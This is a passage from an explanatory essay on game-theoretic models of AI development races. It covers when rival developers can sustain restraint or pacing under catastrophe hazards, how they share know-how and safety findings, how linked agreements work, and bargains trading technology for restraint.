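Below the critical value, cooperation weakens but doesn't collapse. Suppose both developers cut their effort by a share y of the racing level. A defector gains y² in the round when it cheats. Its payoff then falls by 2xy once its rival stops restraining too. The threat of permanent racing works when

y² ≤ δ × 2xy

or y ≤ 2xδ. At δ = 0.25 and x = 0.4, the developers can sustain a cut of 20%, half of the ideal cut. Some restraint is possible at any positive δ, because the temptation to defect from a small cut is very small.

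The game with only two choices behaves differently. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which players can sustain only defection when δ is below 1/2, and full mutual cooperation becomes possible as soon as δ reaches 1/2. A modeller who lets developers choose only between racing and pacing may therefore conclude that an agreement is impossible when a weaker one would hold.

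Dutta and Radner find the same pattern for emissions. The threat of returning to business as usual can sustain some cut at every discount factor, and patient countries can sustain the joint optimum. Their example uses estimates for 1998 and a yearly discount factor of 0.97. World emissions were 6.18 gigatonnes of carbon under business as usual and 4.93 at the joint optimum, and the threat could have held them to 4.36. Countries could in principle have sustained deeper cuts than the joint optimum required, although in Eastern Europe the threat was too weak to support even the optimal cut.

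### Patience also makes racing more valuable

Greater patience usually makes cooperation easier. In the capability game it also raises m, because a patient developer values a lasting advance more. While efforts stay below their limit, this raises all payoffs by the same proportion and leaves the critical value at 1/2. Once efforts reach the limit, greater patience can make restraint harder to sustain.

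With k = 1, η = 2, w = 1 and x = 0.4, the racing effort is 0.25 and the best common effort is 0.15 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, they are 1 and 0.6. Racing effort is then at its maximum, but the best common effort keeps rising with δ. At δ = 0.85, the best common effort is 0.85. Sustaining it would require a δ of about 0.87, so the best agreement narrowly fails, although the developers could still sustain a slightly higher effort of 0.87. Once δ is above about 0.87, the best common effort is also 1, and both developers prefer a joint race at full speed, which is deadlock.

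This happens because capability benefits its owner more than it harms the rival, and nothing in the model makes capability dangerous. Restraint only saves the developers some of the effort they would spend taking business from each other. Most people who want AI developers to slow down are worried that capability is dangerous, and the reduction no longer holds once the model includes that danger.

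### When the reduction fails

The reduction works only if a unit of effort has the same lifetime value in every state, however capable either developer already is. This condition fails in at least three cases that matter for AGI.

Capability may compound, for instance because AI systems help build their successors. Suppose both developers start at 10, pacing adds 10% per round and racing adds 20%. If A races for five rounds while B paces, A reaches 24.9 and B reaches 16.1. If both then race for five rounds, they reach 61.9 and 40.1. The gap grows from 8.8 to 21.8 in those five rounds, although both developers grow at the same rate. In the linear model, the gap stays constant when both make equal efforts. A single defection is therefore more damaging when capability compounds, and it does the most damage early.

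A disaster that ends the game also makes the value of effort depend on the state. If racing adds one percentage point to the chance of such a disaster, it lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.2 when its future is worth 20, but by 2 when its future is worth 200. This causes problems for the reduction when the hazard depends on capability or effort, as it does in most arguments for pacing. A fixed hazard that no developer can influence is harmless because it only lowers δ.

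In a race with a finish line, an extra unit of capability may be worth almost nothing to a developer that is far behind and a great deal to one that needs one more unit to win. Effort can also change how much time is left. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. A developer in such a race can't value an advance by adding up a fixed return over all future rounds, because the advance affects how many rounds there will be.

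When the reduction fails, developers have reason to respond to each other's positions. In the linear game, being behind gives a developer no more reason to race than being ahead, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Even in a linear game, players can choose to respond to the state. Dutta and Radner find some Markov perfect equilibria in which countries' emissions depend on the stock of greenhouse gas. In these equilibria, a high stock can persist because no country has a reason to cut back once it is reached. A low stock can also persist.

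### The folk theorem for stochastic games

Young's proof cites Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem, which assumes that the players face the same payoffs in every round. The theorem covers the linear capability game because of the reduction, but the game needs only an older result by James Friedman, which Fudenberg and Maskin restate. Under that result, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

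Without the reduction, the same threat can fail. In the original form of the capability game, effort lowers a developer's payoff now and raises it only from the next round, so a developer playing a single round would choose zero effort. But developers wouldn't keep choosing zero in a repeated game, because each would want to invest for the future. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, makes the general point that repeating a one-round equilibrium may not be credible when choices affect the state. A player may accept a loss today to reach a state with better payoffs, even if punishment follows.

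Changes of state can also make cooperation easier. Marlats constructs a game with a known last round and three states, each of which is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would unravel in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but here players who have cooperated spend the last rounds in a state where mutual defection gives each player 2, while players who have deviated end up in a state where it gives each only 1. This difference is enough to sustain cooperation for nearly all of a long game. Developers in a race with a known end might therefore show some restraint if their earlier behaviour determined how bad the final rounds would be for them.

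The relevant general result is the one by Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*. It shows that very patient players in a stochastic game can sustain roughly the same range of outcomes as in a repeated game, although they have more ways to deviate. Marlats sets out Dutta's three assumptions:

1. The range of long-run average payoffs that the players could jointly produce is the same from every starting state.
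2. The long-run payoff that each player can secure against the others is also the same from every starting state.
3. Payoffs satisfy the full dimensionality condition, as in the ordinary folk theorem.

The first two mean that the starting state has no lasting importance. They hold if the game is irreducible, which means roughly that no single player can permanently stop the others from returning the game to any given state. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) extends the theorem to noisy public signals, provided the signals are informative enough about who did what. One of its examples of an irreducible game is a market in which a firm gains know-how from each sale and loses some through "organizational forgetting". AI development could resemble this if leads fade and developers that fall behind can catch up.

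A final disaster violates the first assumption, since no developer can earn anything afterwards, whatever the others do. A decisive victory violates the second, because the winner can secure far more than it could before. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game is also the first round of a stochastic game that then enters a state it can never leave. A theorem that covered every such game would imply cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is impossible. So Dutta's theorem suits a race with compounding capability, but it doesn't cover final disaster or decisive victory, the two endings people worry about most.

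Cooperation is still possible in some games that fail these assumptions. In the earlier example with a hazard of 20%, disasters were final, but pacing was still an equilibrium once δ reached about 0.35. The modeller has to check each such game directly, because patience alone no longer guarantees a cooperative equilibrium.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that any repeated game is a stochastic game if its whole history counts as the state. Using the whole history isn't useful, though, because the number of histories grows exponentially. Two developers with two choices each have more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. Fudenberg and Yamamoto recommend keeping the state as small as possible, since including past signals can make a reversible game look irreversible. By that standard, Young's verification status should be a signal, not a state variable,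 unless failing an audit directly changes what a developer can do or earn later.

*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) fits races with a finish line better. Dutta fixes the length of a round and makes the players more patient, whereas Pęski and Wiseman shorten the rounds and keep the players' yearly discount rate and the yearly rate of state changes fixed. Their players can adjust their behaviour often while the state changes rarely, like firms that can change their research spending daily but seldom achieve breakthroughs, which is the example they give. They don't require irreducibility, so in their model the first firm to achieve a breakthrough can capture the market permanently. Shorter rounds also leave a cheater less time to build a decisive lead before its rivals respond.

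In Pęski and Wiseman's model, the outcomes players can sustain depend on the starting state, even when rounds are very short. After every history, each player must expect at least as much from continuing as it could secure by itself from the current state. An agreement that two evenly matched developers could keep may therefore stop being credible once one gets far enough ahead, even if neither has broken it.

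## Choosing the speed of development when safety research lags behind

A leader may abandon an agreement because its lead is too valuable to give up, or because both developers are so far ahead of safety research that waiting for it to catch up would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for both reasons. Its two firms see each other's capabilities immediately and can change their speed of development at any moment.

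### The game

Each firm chooses the speed at which its capability grows, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold X, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. The state consists of X and the two firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂.

The hazard depends only on the capability of the more advanced firm. It is zero up to X and positive above X, where it may grow with the distance from X, but never at an increasing rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Pausing above X doesn't remove the hazard, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard disappears once all firms have stopped.

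Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where j is its rival and α > β > 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that races alone for 0.1 units of time raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both race for that long, both profits rise by about 11%. Development itself costs nothing. An advance raises profit by the same proportion however capable a firm already is, so firms only need to consider two distances: how far the frontier is above the threshold, and how far apart the firms are.

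When firms can react instantly, the same strategies can lead to more than one path of development. Suppose two firms race except when they are exactly on the threshold, where they match the threshold's speed. They could stay on the threshold or pass straight through it, since their speed at a single instant has no effect on capability. Fudenberg and Koh allow both paths and assume each firm values its strategy by the best path available.

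### What racing and pacing are worth

Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate r = 3, and let the hazard be a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on the threshold with capabilities of zero, so each initially earns 1 per unit of time. If both pace, they advance at speed 1/2 and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) = 0.5 without any danger. Pacing forever is worth

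1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β = 1, and the hazard works like extra discounting. Racing forever is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

These rates look large because the unit of time is long. If r = 3 stands for a discount rate of 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, and a hazard of 0.9 is 3% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh summarize a hazard that grows with distance above the threshold by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The effective hazard is a weighted average of the hazards a race would pass through, with less weight on dates that the firms discount heavily or are unlikely to survive to see. In one of their examples, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. With g = 1/2, a race moves away from the threshold at speed 1/2, so the hazard rises from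 zero to 3.2 in one unit of time. The effective hazard in this example is 0.9.

### Three ranges of hazard

The main theorem concerns two profiles of Markov strategies. In the racing profile, both firms race in every state. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races, while the firm ahead chooses the best moment to stop and wait for its rival, or never stops. Once tied, the firms race if they are below the threshold, match its speed when they reach it, pause if slightly above it, and race if far above it.

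Theorem 1 gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the first, the racing profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and firms tied on the threshold can't pace forever in any Markov perfect equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria. Above the second, the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium, but the pacing profile still is. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

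| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Profiles in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff depends on the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by abandoning pacing and racing forever. The worst its rival can do is race too, so the firm gets at least the value of a joint race. At a hazard of 0.3, that value is 0.435, more than the 0.400 from pacing, so no threat can deter the firm. Despite its name, the "racing only" result rules out only permanent pacing, not equilibria in which firms pace for a while and race later.

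The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader benefits from slowing down even if its follower will race regardless. A leader on the threshold that matches the threshold's speed avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − g) units of capability per unit of time, each worth α in proportional profit growth. Slowing down for a while is therefore worthwhile once λ exceeds (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each regains β for every unit of capability its rival forgoes, so the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

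Only a firm that is strictly ahead can make this second deviation. If a firm is tied with a rival that will never stop, then by Tan's reasoning it races however dangerous racing is, because slowing down wouldn't reduce the hazard. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is not an equilibrium because a leader would do better to slow down.

The prisoner's dilemma found in the one-round games does not arise here. Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer a joint race, as in deadlock. Between the cutoffs, both prefer joint pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. A firm can't profit from racing while its rival paces, because the rival sees the change and responds at once. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, firms are again tempted to race while their rivals pace, and pacing is harder to sustain.

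Patience also matters less when firms respond to each other immediately. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs don't depend on r, because a firm that breaks away has no period of undisturbed gains to weigh against later losses. But if the hazard grows with distance, patience favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

### Whether a leader waits

Between the cutoffs, a firm's willingness to give up a lead depends on what it expects its rival to do once they tie. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the leader waits by pacing at speed 1/2 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, waiting is worth about 0.370 times the leader's current profit rate, compared with 0.345 for continuing to race. But if the follower keeps racing after the tie, waiting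 and then racing is worth 0.340, so the leader does better to keep racing from the start.

The follower benefits from racing while the leader waits. Catching up increases its profit without adding to the hazard, and the leader would be less willing to wait if the follower moved slowly.

How big a lead would a firm give up? In this example, waiting with a lead of G is worth

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3)e^(−6G)

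where 1/3 is what pacing would be worth to a leader whose racing follower never caught up. At a hazard of 0.9, this exceeds the 0.345 from racing on as long as G is below about 0.29. A leader at that limit earns about 2.4 times as much as its follower, so the lead it is willing to give up is substantial. At a hazard of 0.6 the limit is only about 0.04. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits whatever the size of its lead.

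Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. Firms tied above the threshold still face the hazard during a pause, so they pause only if safety research will catch up soon. At a hazard of 0.9, they pause if they are up to about 0.06 above the threshold, and beyond that they race forever. On the yearly scale, 0.06 is about two years of full-speed development, which safety research would need almost four years to match. Firms beyond that point race even though they are following the pacing profile, and the same happens above the upper cutoff if they start far enough ahead of safety research. So "pacing only" doesn't mean that dangerous firms will stop. An agreement can hold if firms make it before crossing the threshold, but fail at the same hazard if they make it later.

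If the hazard is constant, a leader either pauses immediately or never pauses. If the hazard grows with distance, a leader slightly above the threshold may race a little further and then pause. Fudenberg and Koh give an example where this happens even though the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff.

### Faster safety research

When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, firms that pace give up only a tenth of their maximum speed instead of half, and the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, racing was previously the only one of the two profiles in equilibrium, but now only pacing is. Pacing is now worth 0.476, while racing is still worth 0.435.

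Assuming a constant hazard makes faster safety research look more helpful than it would be if the hazard grew with distance, because a constant hazard is just as high close to the threshold as far above it. If the hazard grows with distance, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on the cost of pacing is at least as strong, so faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain. But when the hazard is proportional to distance, even a g very close to 1 doesn't by itself eliminate the racing equilibrium. With the profits in the example and a g of 0.5, pacing becomes possible when the hazard rises by about 2.9 per unit of distance, and racing stops being an equilibrium at about 7.5. As g approaches 1, these values fall only to 2 and 4.

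Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that racing labs can respond to better safety research by speeding up. In the model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research while safety knowledge accumulates. Three labs that each choose a 50% share face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower that chance to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they raise their capability share to 61%, so it falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms can't speed up in response because they are already at full speed.

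### Threats and turns

The strategies so far depend only on the current state. Letting them also depend on past play doesn't widen the range of hazards at which firms can pace permanently. Proposition 3 considers pacing enforced by grim trigger. Provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability the firms will reach. With exponential profits, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.9 the trigger works, because a firm that stops pacing gets 0.345 instead of 0.400. At 0.3 no history-dependent strategy can sustain pacing, because a firm can secure 0.435 by racing.

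The ceiling on the hazard keeps the threat to race forever credible. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader wouldn't carry out that threat, but the pacing profile doesn't depend on it.

Proposition 3 also covers profits that aren't exponential, as long as the proportional gain from a firm's own progress never falls below some positive minimum. For these profits, the comparison has to favor pacing at every later capability level. If firms know that racing will become the better option at some level, they can't sustain permanent pacing now, although the proposition doesn't rule out pacing until then.

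Memory does allow other kinds of outcome, including ones that are worse for everybody else. Exponential profits reward large leads. When both firms have a capability of 1, their combined profit rate is about 5.4, but when one has 1 and the other 0, it is about 7.8. Two firms might therefore earn more by taking turns in front than by staying level. Theorem 2 shows that they can't do this if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and, in addition,

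r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

where λ is the effective hazard. Each firm can secure the racing value for itself, and with this much discounting no other path gives the two firms as much in total. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold then leads to permanent racing. In the example the right-hand side is 5, so at a hazard of 0.3 the condition fails with r = 3 and holds with r = 5.

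When r + λ < α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, Proposition 2 constructs an equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, then they swap. Any departure leads to permanent racing. The example's discount rate is too high to satisfy r + λ < α, but r = 1.1 and λ = 0.6 satisfy it with the other values unchanged. Pacing is then worth about 1.67 and joint racing about 1.43, while each firm gets more than 10 by taking turns.

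The first turn in this construction lasts three units of time and has an 83% chance of ending in disaster. The firms accept this risk because the active firm's profit grows about 400-fold if no disaster occurs. Taking turns in this way is cooperation in the game-theoretic sense, enforced by the same threat as pacing, but far more dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that profits grow exponentially without limit. When r + λ < α, a firm that raced forever while its rival stood still would have an infinite expected payoff.

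The other half of Theorem 2 limits the probability of disaster in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for firms that start tied on the threshold with r > α and g > 1/2. The proof starts with the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing, then considers what it could guarantee by pausing first. A firm that pauses is partly protected because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so wants to avoid one. Taking this into account can raise the guaranteed payoff, and repeating the argument can raise it again. An equilibrium with too much risk would give at least one firm less than its guaranteed payoff, so no such equilibrium can exist.

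The bound is weak at moderate hazards. Up to the upper cutoff, joint racing is an equilibrium, so a bound that covers every equilibrium can't be lower than the probability that a joint race ends in disaster. Above the cutoff, the bound is tighter only if pausing guarantees a higher payoff than racing does. With g = 0.9, the original discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, pausing doesn't guarantee a higher payoff at any hazard up to 6, which is 30 times the upper cutoff.

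### How much depends on the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh prove these results for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, they sketch an extension to any number of firms that can observe each other immediately. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and have reason to stop too. Gan finds that adding labs makes catastrophe more likely when labs can't respond to each other. In an illustrative scenario where each lab's share of the total hazard shrinks as labs are added, two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four labs put in 95% and face an 81% chance. If each lab's own hazard stays fixed instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

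The assumption that safety research moves at a fixed speed is harder to defend, since competition can draw resources away from safety work, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If firms that paced moved some of their researchers to safety, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. Racing would lower g and make pacing harder to sustain if it drew researchers away from safety. Safety researchers may also need capable systems to study, in which case slower capability development could also slow the threshold's rise.

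The game assumes that a follower can run at full speed whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers advance partly by drawing on American work, and estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. In the extreme case, a follower could only match the leader's speed, so the leader could slow down and still keep its lead. At a hazard of 0.9, it would get a payoff of 0.400 from slowing down and 0.345 from racing, so it would slow down without having to trust its rival. Real followers are somewhere between these two cases, so the model probably overstates how much a leader loses by waiting.

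In the model, both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe during the period of fastest progress as the main case and 25% as a lower one. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but they give little reason to expect rival firms to agree. If the firms disagree, the less worried one can set off a race, as in the one-round hazard example, and the more worried one can't make that race safer by falling behind.

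Some of the simplifications make pacing look harder than it may be. Development costs, the only reason to slow down in the linear capability game, would give firms another reason to do so here. The assumption of exponential profits may also exaggerate the reward for advancing. The economist Jason Furman argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026) that fewer users will need the very best model over time. That would suggest a smaller α, which would lower both cutoffs. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may not work. A rival's progress does more harm in these areas, so β is larger. Raising β from 1 to 1.8 in the example lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the second at 1. Fiercer rivalry therefore makes pacing possible at lower hazards, because joint progress earns the firms less, but it doesn't make racing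 less stable.

The discount rate has to exceed α − β, or a joint race without risk would have infinite value. The model therefore can't describe firms that discount at 10% a year and expect joint racing to double their profits every year, because it assumes that growth continues forever. It fits a long period of moderate growth better than a short boom.

Profit is also a poor guide to society's interests. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, even though a joint race that never stops is certain to end in disaster. They could choose differently if they also counted some of society's losses. If a firm added outside losses equal to two-thirds of the future profits a disaster would destroy, it would treat a hazard of 0.3 as if it were 0.5, which is just high enough to make pacing possible.

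## Sharing information as a second choice

In the models so far, developers mainly choose how fast to build. In Young's model, they can also share what they know, but sharing has no downside for them. Real developers have reasons to withhold information, and those reasons depend on what the information is.

| What A shares | Effect on B | Effect on A | Does sharing need a threat behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
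| Capability know-how, such as a training method | Builds better products | Loses part of its lead | Yes |
| A safety finding, such as a way to detect a dangerous flaw | Runs less risk of disaster | Faces less risk from B's systems, but may lose part of its lead | Only if the lower risk is worth less to A than the lost lead |
| Facts about its own progress, such as the size of a training run | Can check whether A is pacing, and can adjust its own speed | Gains if the news reassures or discourages B, loses if it spurs B on | Usually, because a developer that is cheating wants to hide it |

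### Know-how as a gift

Suppose each developer has a piece of know-how to give away in each round. It is worth b to the rival and costs the giver c in lost lead. With b = 5 and c = 2, the round payoffs are:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma whenever b is greater than c. A developer that withholds while its rival shares gets T = b, mutual sharing gives R = b − c, and mutual withholding gives P = 0. The critical discount factor for grim trigger is therefore

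(b − (b − c))/(b − 0) = c/b

which is 0.4 here. If c is greater than b, the gift costs the giver more than it helps the rival, and two developers who always share are worse off than two who never do.

The linear capability game can be used to interpret these numbers roughly. In each round of that game, a unit of capability added 1 to its owner's payoff and subtracted 0.4 from the rival's. If A teaches B how to gain a unit and keeps its own know-how, c/b is 0.4 however long the advance stays useful. Sharing is therefore easier to sustain than restraint, which needed a discount factor of 0.5. But fiercer rivalry hinders sharing more than it hinders restraint. If a rival's capability did twice as much harm, sharing would need a discount factor of 0.8, while restraint would still need 0.5.

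Sharing less doesn't help if the sharer's loss and the recipient's benefit shrink in proportion. With restraint, by contrast, a small enough cut was possible at any positive δ. But developers can choose what they share, and a developer may lose very little by sharing an older method that its rival would soon discover anyway.

### Safety findings

A safety finding can benefit the developer that gives it away, because a disaster caused by its rival's system would hurt both. Let v be the value to the giver of lowering its own risk this way. A developer that shares when its rival does not then gets v − c. If v is greater than c, a developer shares regardless of what its rival does, even in a single round and without any threat of punishment. If v is smaller, the giver loses c − v on net, and the critical discount factor is (c − v)/b.

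For example, suppose the finding lowers the chance of a final disaster by 1.5 percentage points. To a developer whose future is worth 200, that reduction is worth 3, which exceeds the cost of 2. To a developer whose future is worth 20, it is worth only 0.3, so sharing needs a δ of at least 0.34. Developers with more to lose from a disaster should be more willing to share safety findings without a promise of anything in return.

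This assumes that the rival uses the finding to become safer and doesn't also speed up. Gan's racing labs responded to better safety research by moving more of their computing power into capabilities, which cancelled part of the benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines this risk compensation in races between states. If the rival's response reduced the benefit from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5, v would fall to 1 for the developer with a future worth 200, and sharing would again need a threat.

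### Incomplete disclosures

A developer can also share something while holding back the important part. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies this problem among firms that agree to report security breaches to each other. A report helps the other firms protect themselves, but it takes the reporting firm time, harms its reputation and perhaps loses it customers. With two firms, the paper's example has the same payoffs as the gift model, with b as the value of a report and c as the cost of making it.

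With N firms, each report has N − 1 readers. If the cost of sharing a report doesn't depend on how many firms read it, the critical discount factor under perfect monitoring falls to c/((N − 1)b), or 0.2 for three firms with the numbers above. A fixed cost may be realistic for reports of an embarrassing breach, but it is less realistic for capability know-how, where every extra recipient is another stronger competitor. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of recipients, the critical value stays at c/b.

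Firms can't directly see whether a rival's report is complete. In the first version of the game, an outside monitor publishes a rating of each firm. With probability α, the monitor flags a firm that conceals information, and with probability ε, it flags an honest firm. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full disclosure despite mistakes in the ratings.

Their two-firm example uses future payoffs as the penalty. If the monitor flags only one firm, that firm gets less in future and the other gets more. If it flags both or neither, nothing changes. Simplifying their algebra, the flagged firm has to lose future payoffs with a present value of

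c/(α − ε)

With c = 2, a monitor that catches 80% of concealment and wrongly flags 10% of honest firms requires a penalty of 2.86. With rates of 95% and 5%, the penalty falls to 2.22. Mistaken penalties don't reduce the firms' combined payoff, because one firm gains what the other loses. Mistakes would reduce it if every alarm ended the agreement.

In the second version there is no monitor, but the firms tell each other whom they suspect. They have no reason to lie because a firm's report affects only other firms' future payoffs. The theorem behind this result requires at least three firms, so two developers on their own can't use this solution. Naghizadeh and Liu show that disclosure is possible if firms are patient enough, but they leave open whether any particular firm is patient enough and how the patience required depends on the accuracy of the monitoring.

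### Linking sharing to restraint

Developers who both share and restrain themselves can threaten to stop doing both if a rival breaks either promise. In the earlier example with a hazard of 20%, where a disaster cost only one round's earnings, a developer gained 12 − 10 = 2 by racing and then lost 10 − 8.8 = 1.2 in each later round. In the gift example, it gains 2 by withholding and then loses 3 in each later round. In terms of this gain and loss, the condition for grim trigger is

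δ ≥ gain/(gain + loss)

| Agreement | Immediate gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint alone | 2 | 1.2 | 0.625 |
| Sharing alone | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Both, with a breach of either ending both | 4 | 4.2 | 0.49 |

When the two agreements are linked, a developer that plans to cheat on one may as well cheat on both, since it will lose both anyway. Its gains from cheating therefore add up, as do its losses. At δ = 0.5, the later losses have a present value equal to one round's loss. The threat to stop sharing is then stronger than it needs to be by 1, while the threat to resume racing is too weak by 0.8. Linking the agreements lets the surplus cover the shortfall.

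The logic comes from *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which studied firms that compete in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates it with two markets in which price-fixing requires a discount factor of at least 1/2 per period. If the first market's discount factor is δ and periods in the second last twice as long, the second's discount factor is δ², so collusion there requires δ to be at least 0.707. When the markets are linked, collusion in both requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. Linking information sharing to limits on speed could have a similar effect if developers exchanged findings every quarter but could judge each other's speed only twice a year.

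Linking doesn't always help. As Neubauer (1999) notes, it makes no difference when the firms and markets are identical, because neither market has spare deterrence. It can also do harm. At δ = 0.45, sharing would survive on its own, but the combined agreement fails because a developer that breaks both promises gains 4 and loses only about 3.4. Developers would do better to share information and give up on restraint.

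These calculations assume that a developer values the two agreements at the sum of their payoffs. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* considers firms that value extra profit less as their profits rise, for instance because of taxes or how they pay managers. For such firms, linking markets always helps cooperation, and may sustain it in every market when it would otherwise fail in all of them. Suppose a developer values its total earnings by their square root and plays two games, each with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under grim trigger, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.43 in only one game, 0.46 in both games without linking, and 0.41 in both with linking.

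Mistaken accusations are a more serious problem. Thomas gives an example in which each market has a 1/4 chance of a bad outcome that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, the chance that both agreements collapse is 1/16. If a bad outcome in either market ends both agreements, it rises to 7/16.

Thomas also finds that when one market is perfectly observable and the other is noisy, linking the two adds nothing if firms can already sustain some collusion in the noisy one. Developers may be in this position if they can easily tell whether promised know-how has arrived but not how fast a rival is building. The figure of 0.49 is therefore a best case that assumes everyone sees every breach.

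### Trading know-how for restraint

A developer that is far behind may have no know-how worth trading, but it can offer to stop racing. Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models such a bargain between two states. In each round, a state that does research pays a cost and may make a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser.

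Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader stays ahead, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to how they would behave without one, which in the cases below means racing.

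In the main example, an active researcher has a 40% chance of a discovery per round, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative, and δ is 0.95. The payoff is 1 per round for winning and −4 for losing. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is two, both sides keep the bargain. If it is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing because it no longer fears the laggard enough.

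Raising the stakes can make this bargain easier to keep. In the example, when the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, no gap works because the leader has too little to fear from a race. If the ordinary benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a bargain. If they are very large, no gap would lead both sides to keep the bargain. Between these extremes, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

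A leader could instead pay the laggard not to race, but the gap between them would then grow. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the deal could unravel from the beginning. Sharing technology avoids this problem by preserving the laggard's ability to return to the race. In some cases, though, payments work and technology sharing doesn't.

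Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the bargain can hold even when one side can't monitor the other. If the leader can't see the laggard's research, the laggard may still avoid secret work because it is too expensive or too likely to cause an accident that exposes it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse even when nobody cheats, because an unlucky leader can run out of discoveries that the laggard lacks.

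The draft's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The evidence that this exchange limited the spread of weapons is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite research linking civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that a state pursues weapons. They also cite a historian who rejects the view that the treaty was such a bargain. Security guarantees also gave some states less reason to build weapons.

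The bargain also does less for safety than the pacing agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It prevents the laggard's accidents, but the leader continues its own research without having to wait for safety research. The result depends on the assumption that technology the leader has already tested is harmless when the laggard uses it.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

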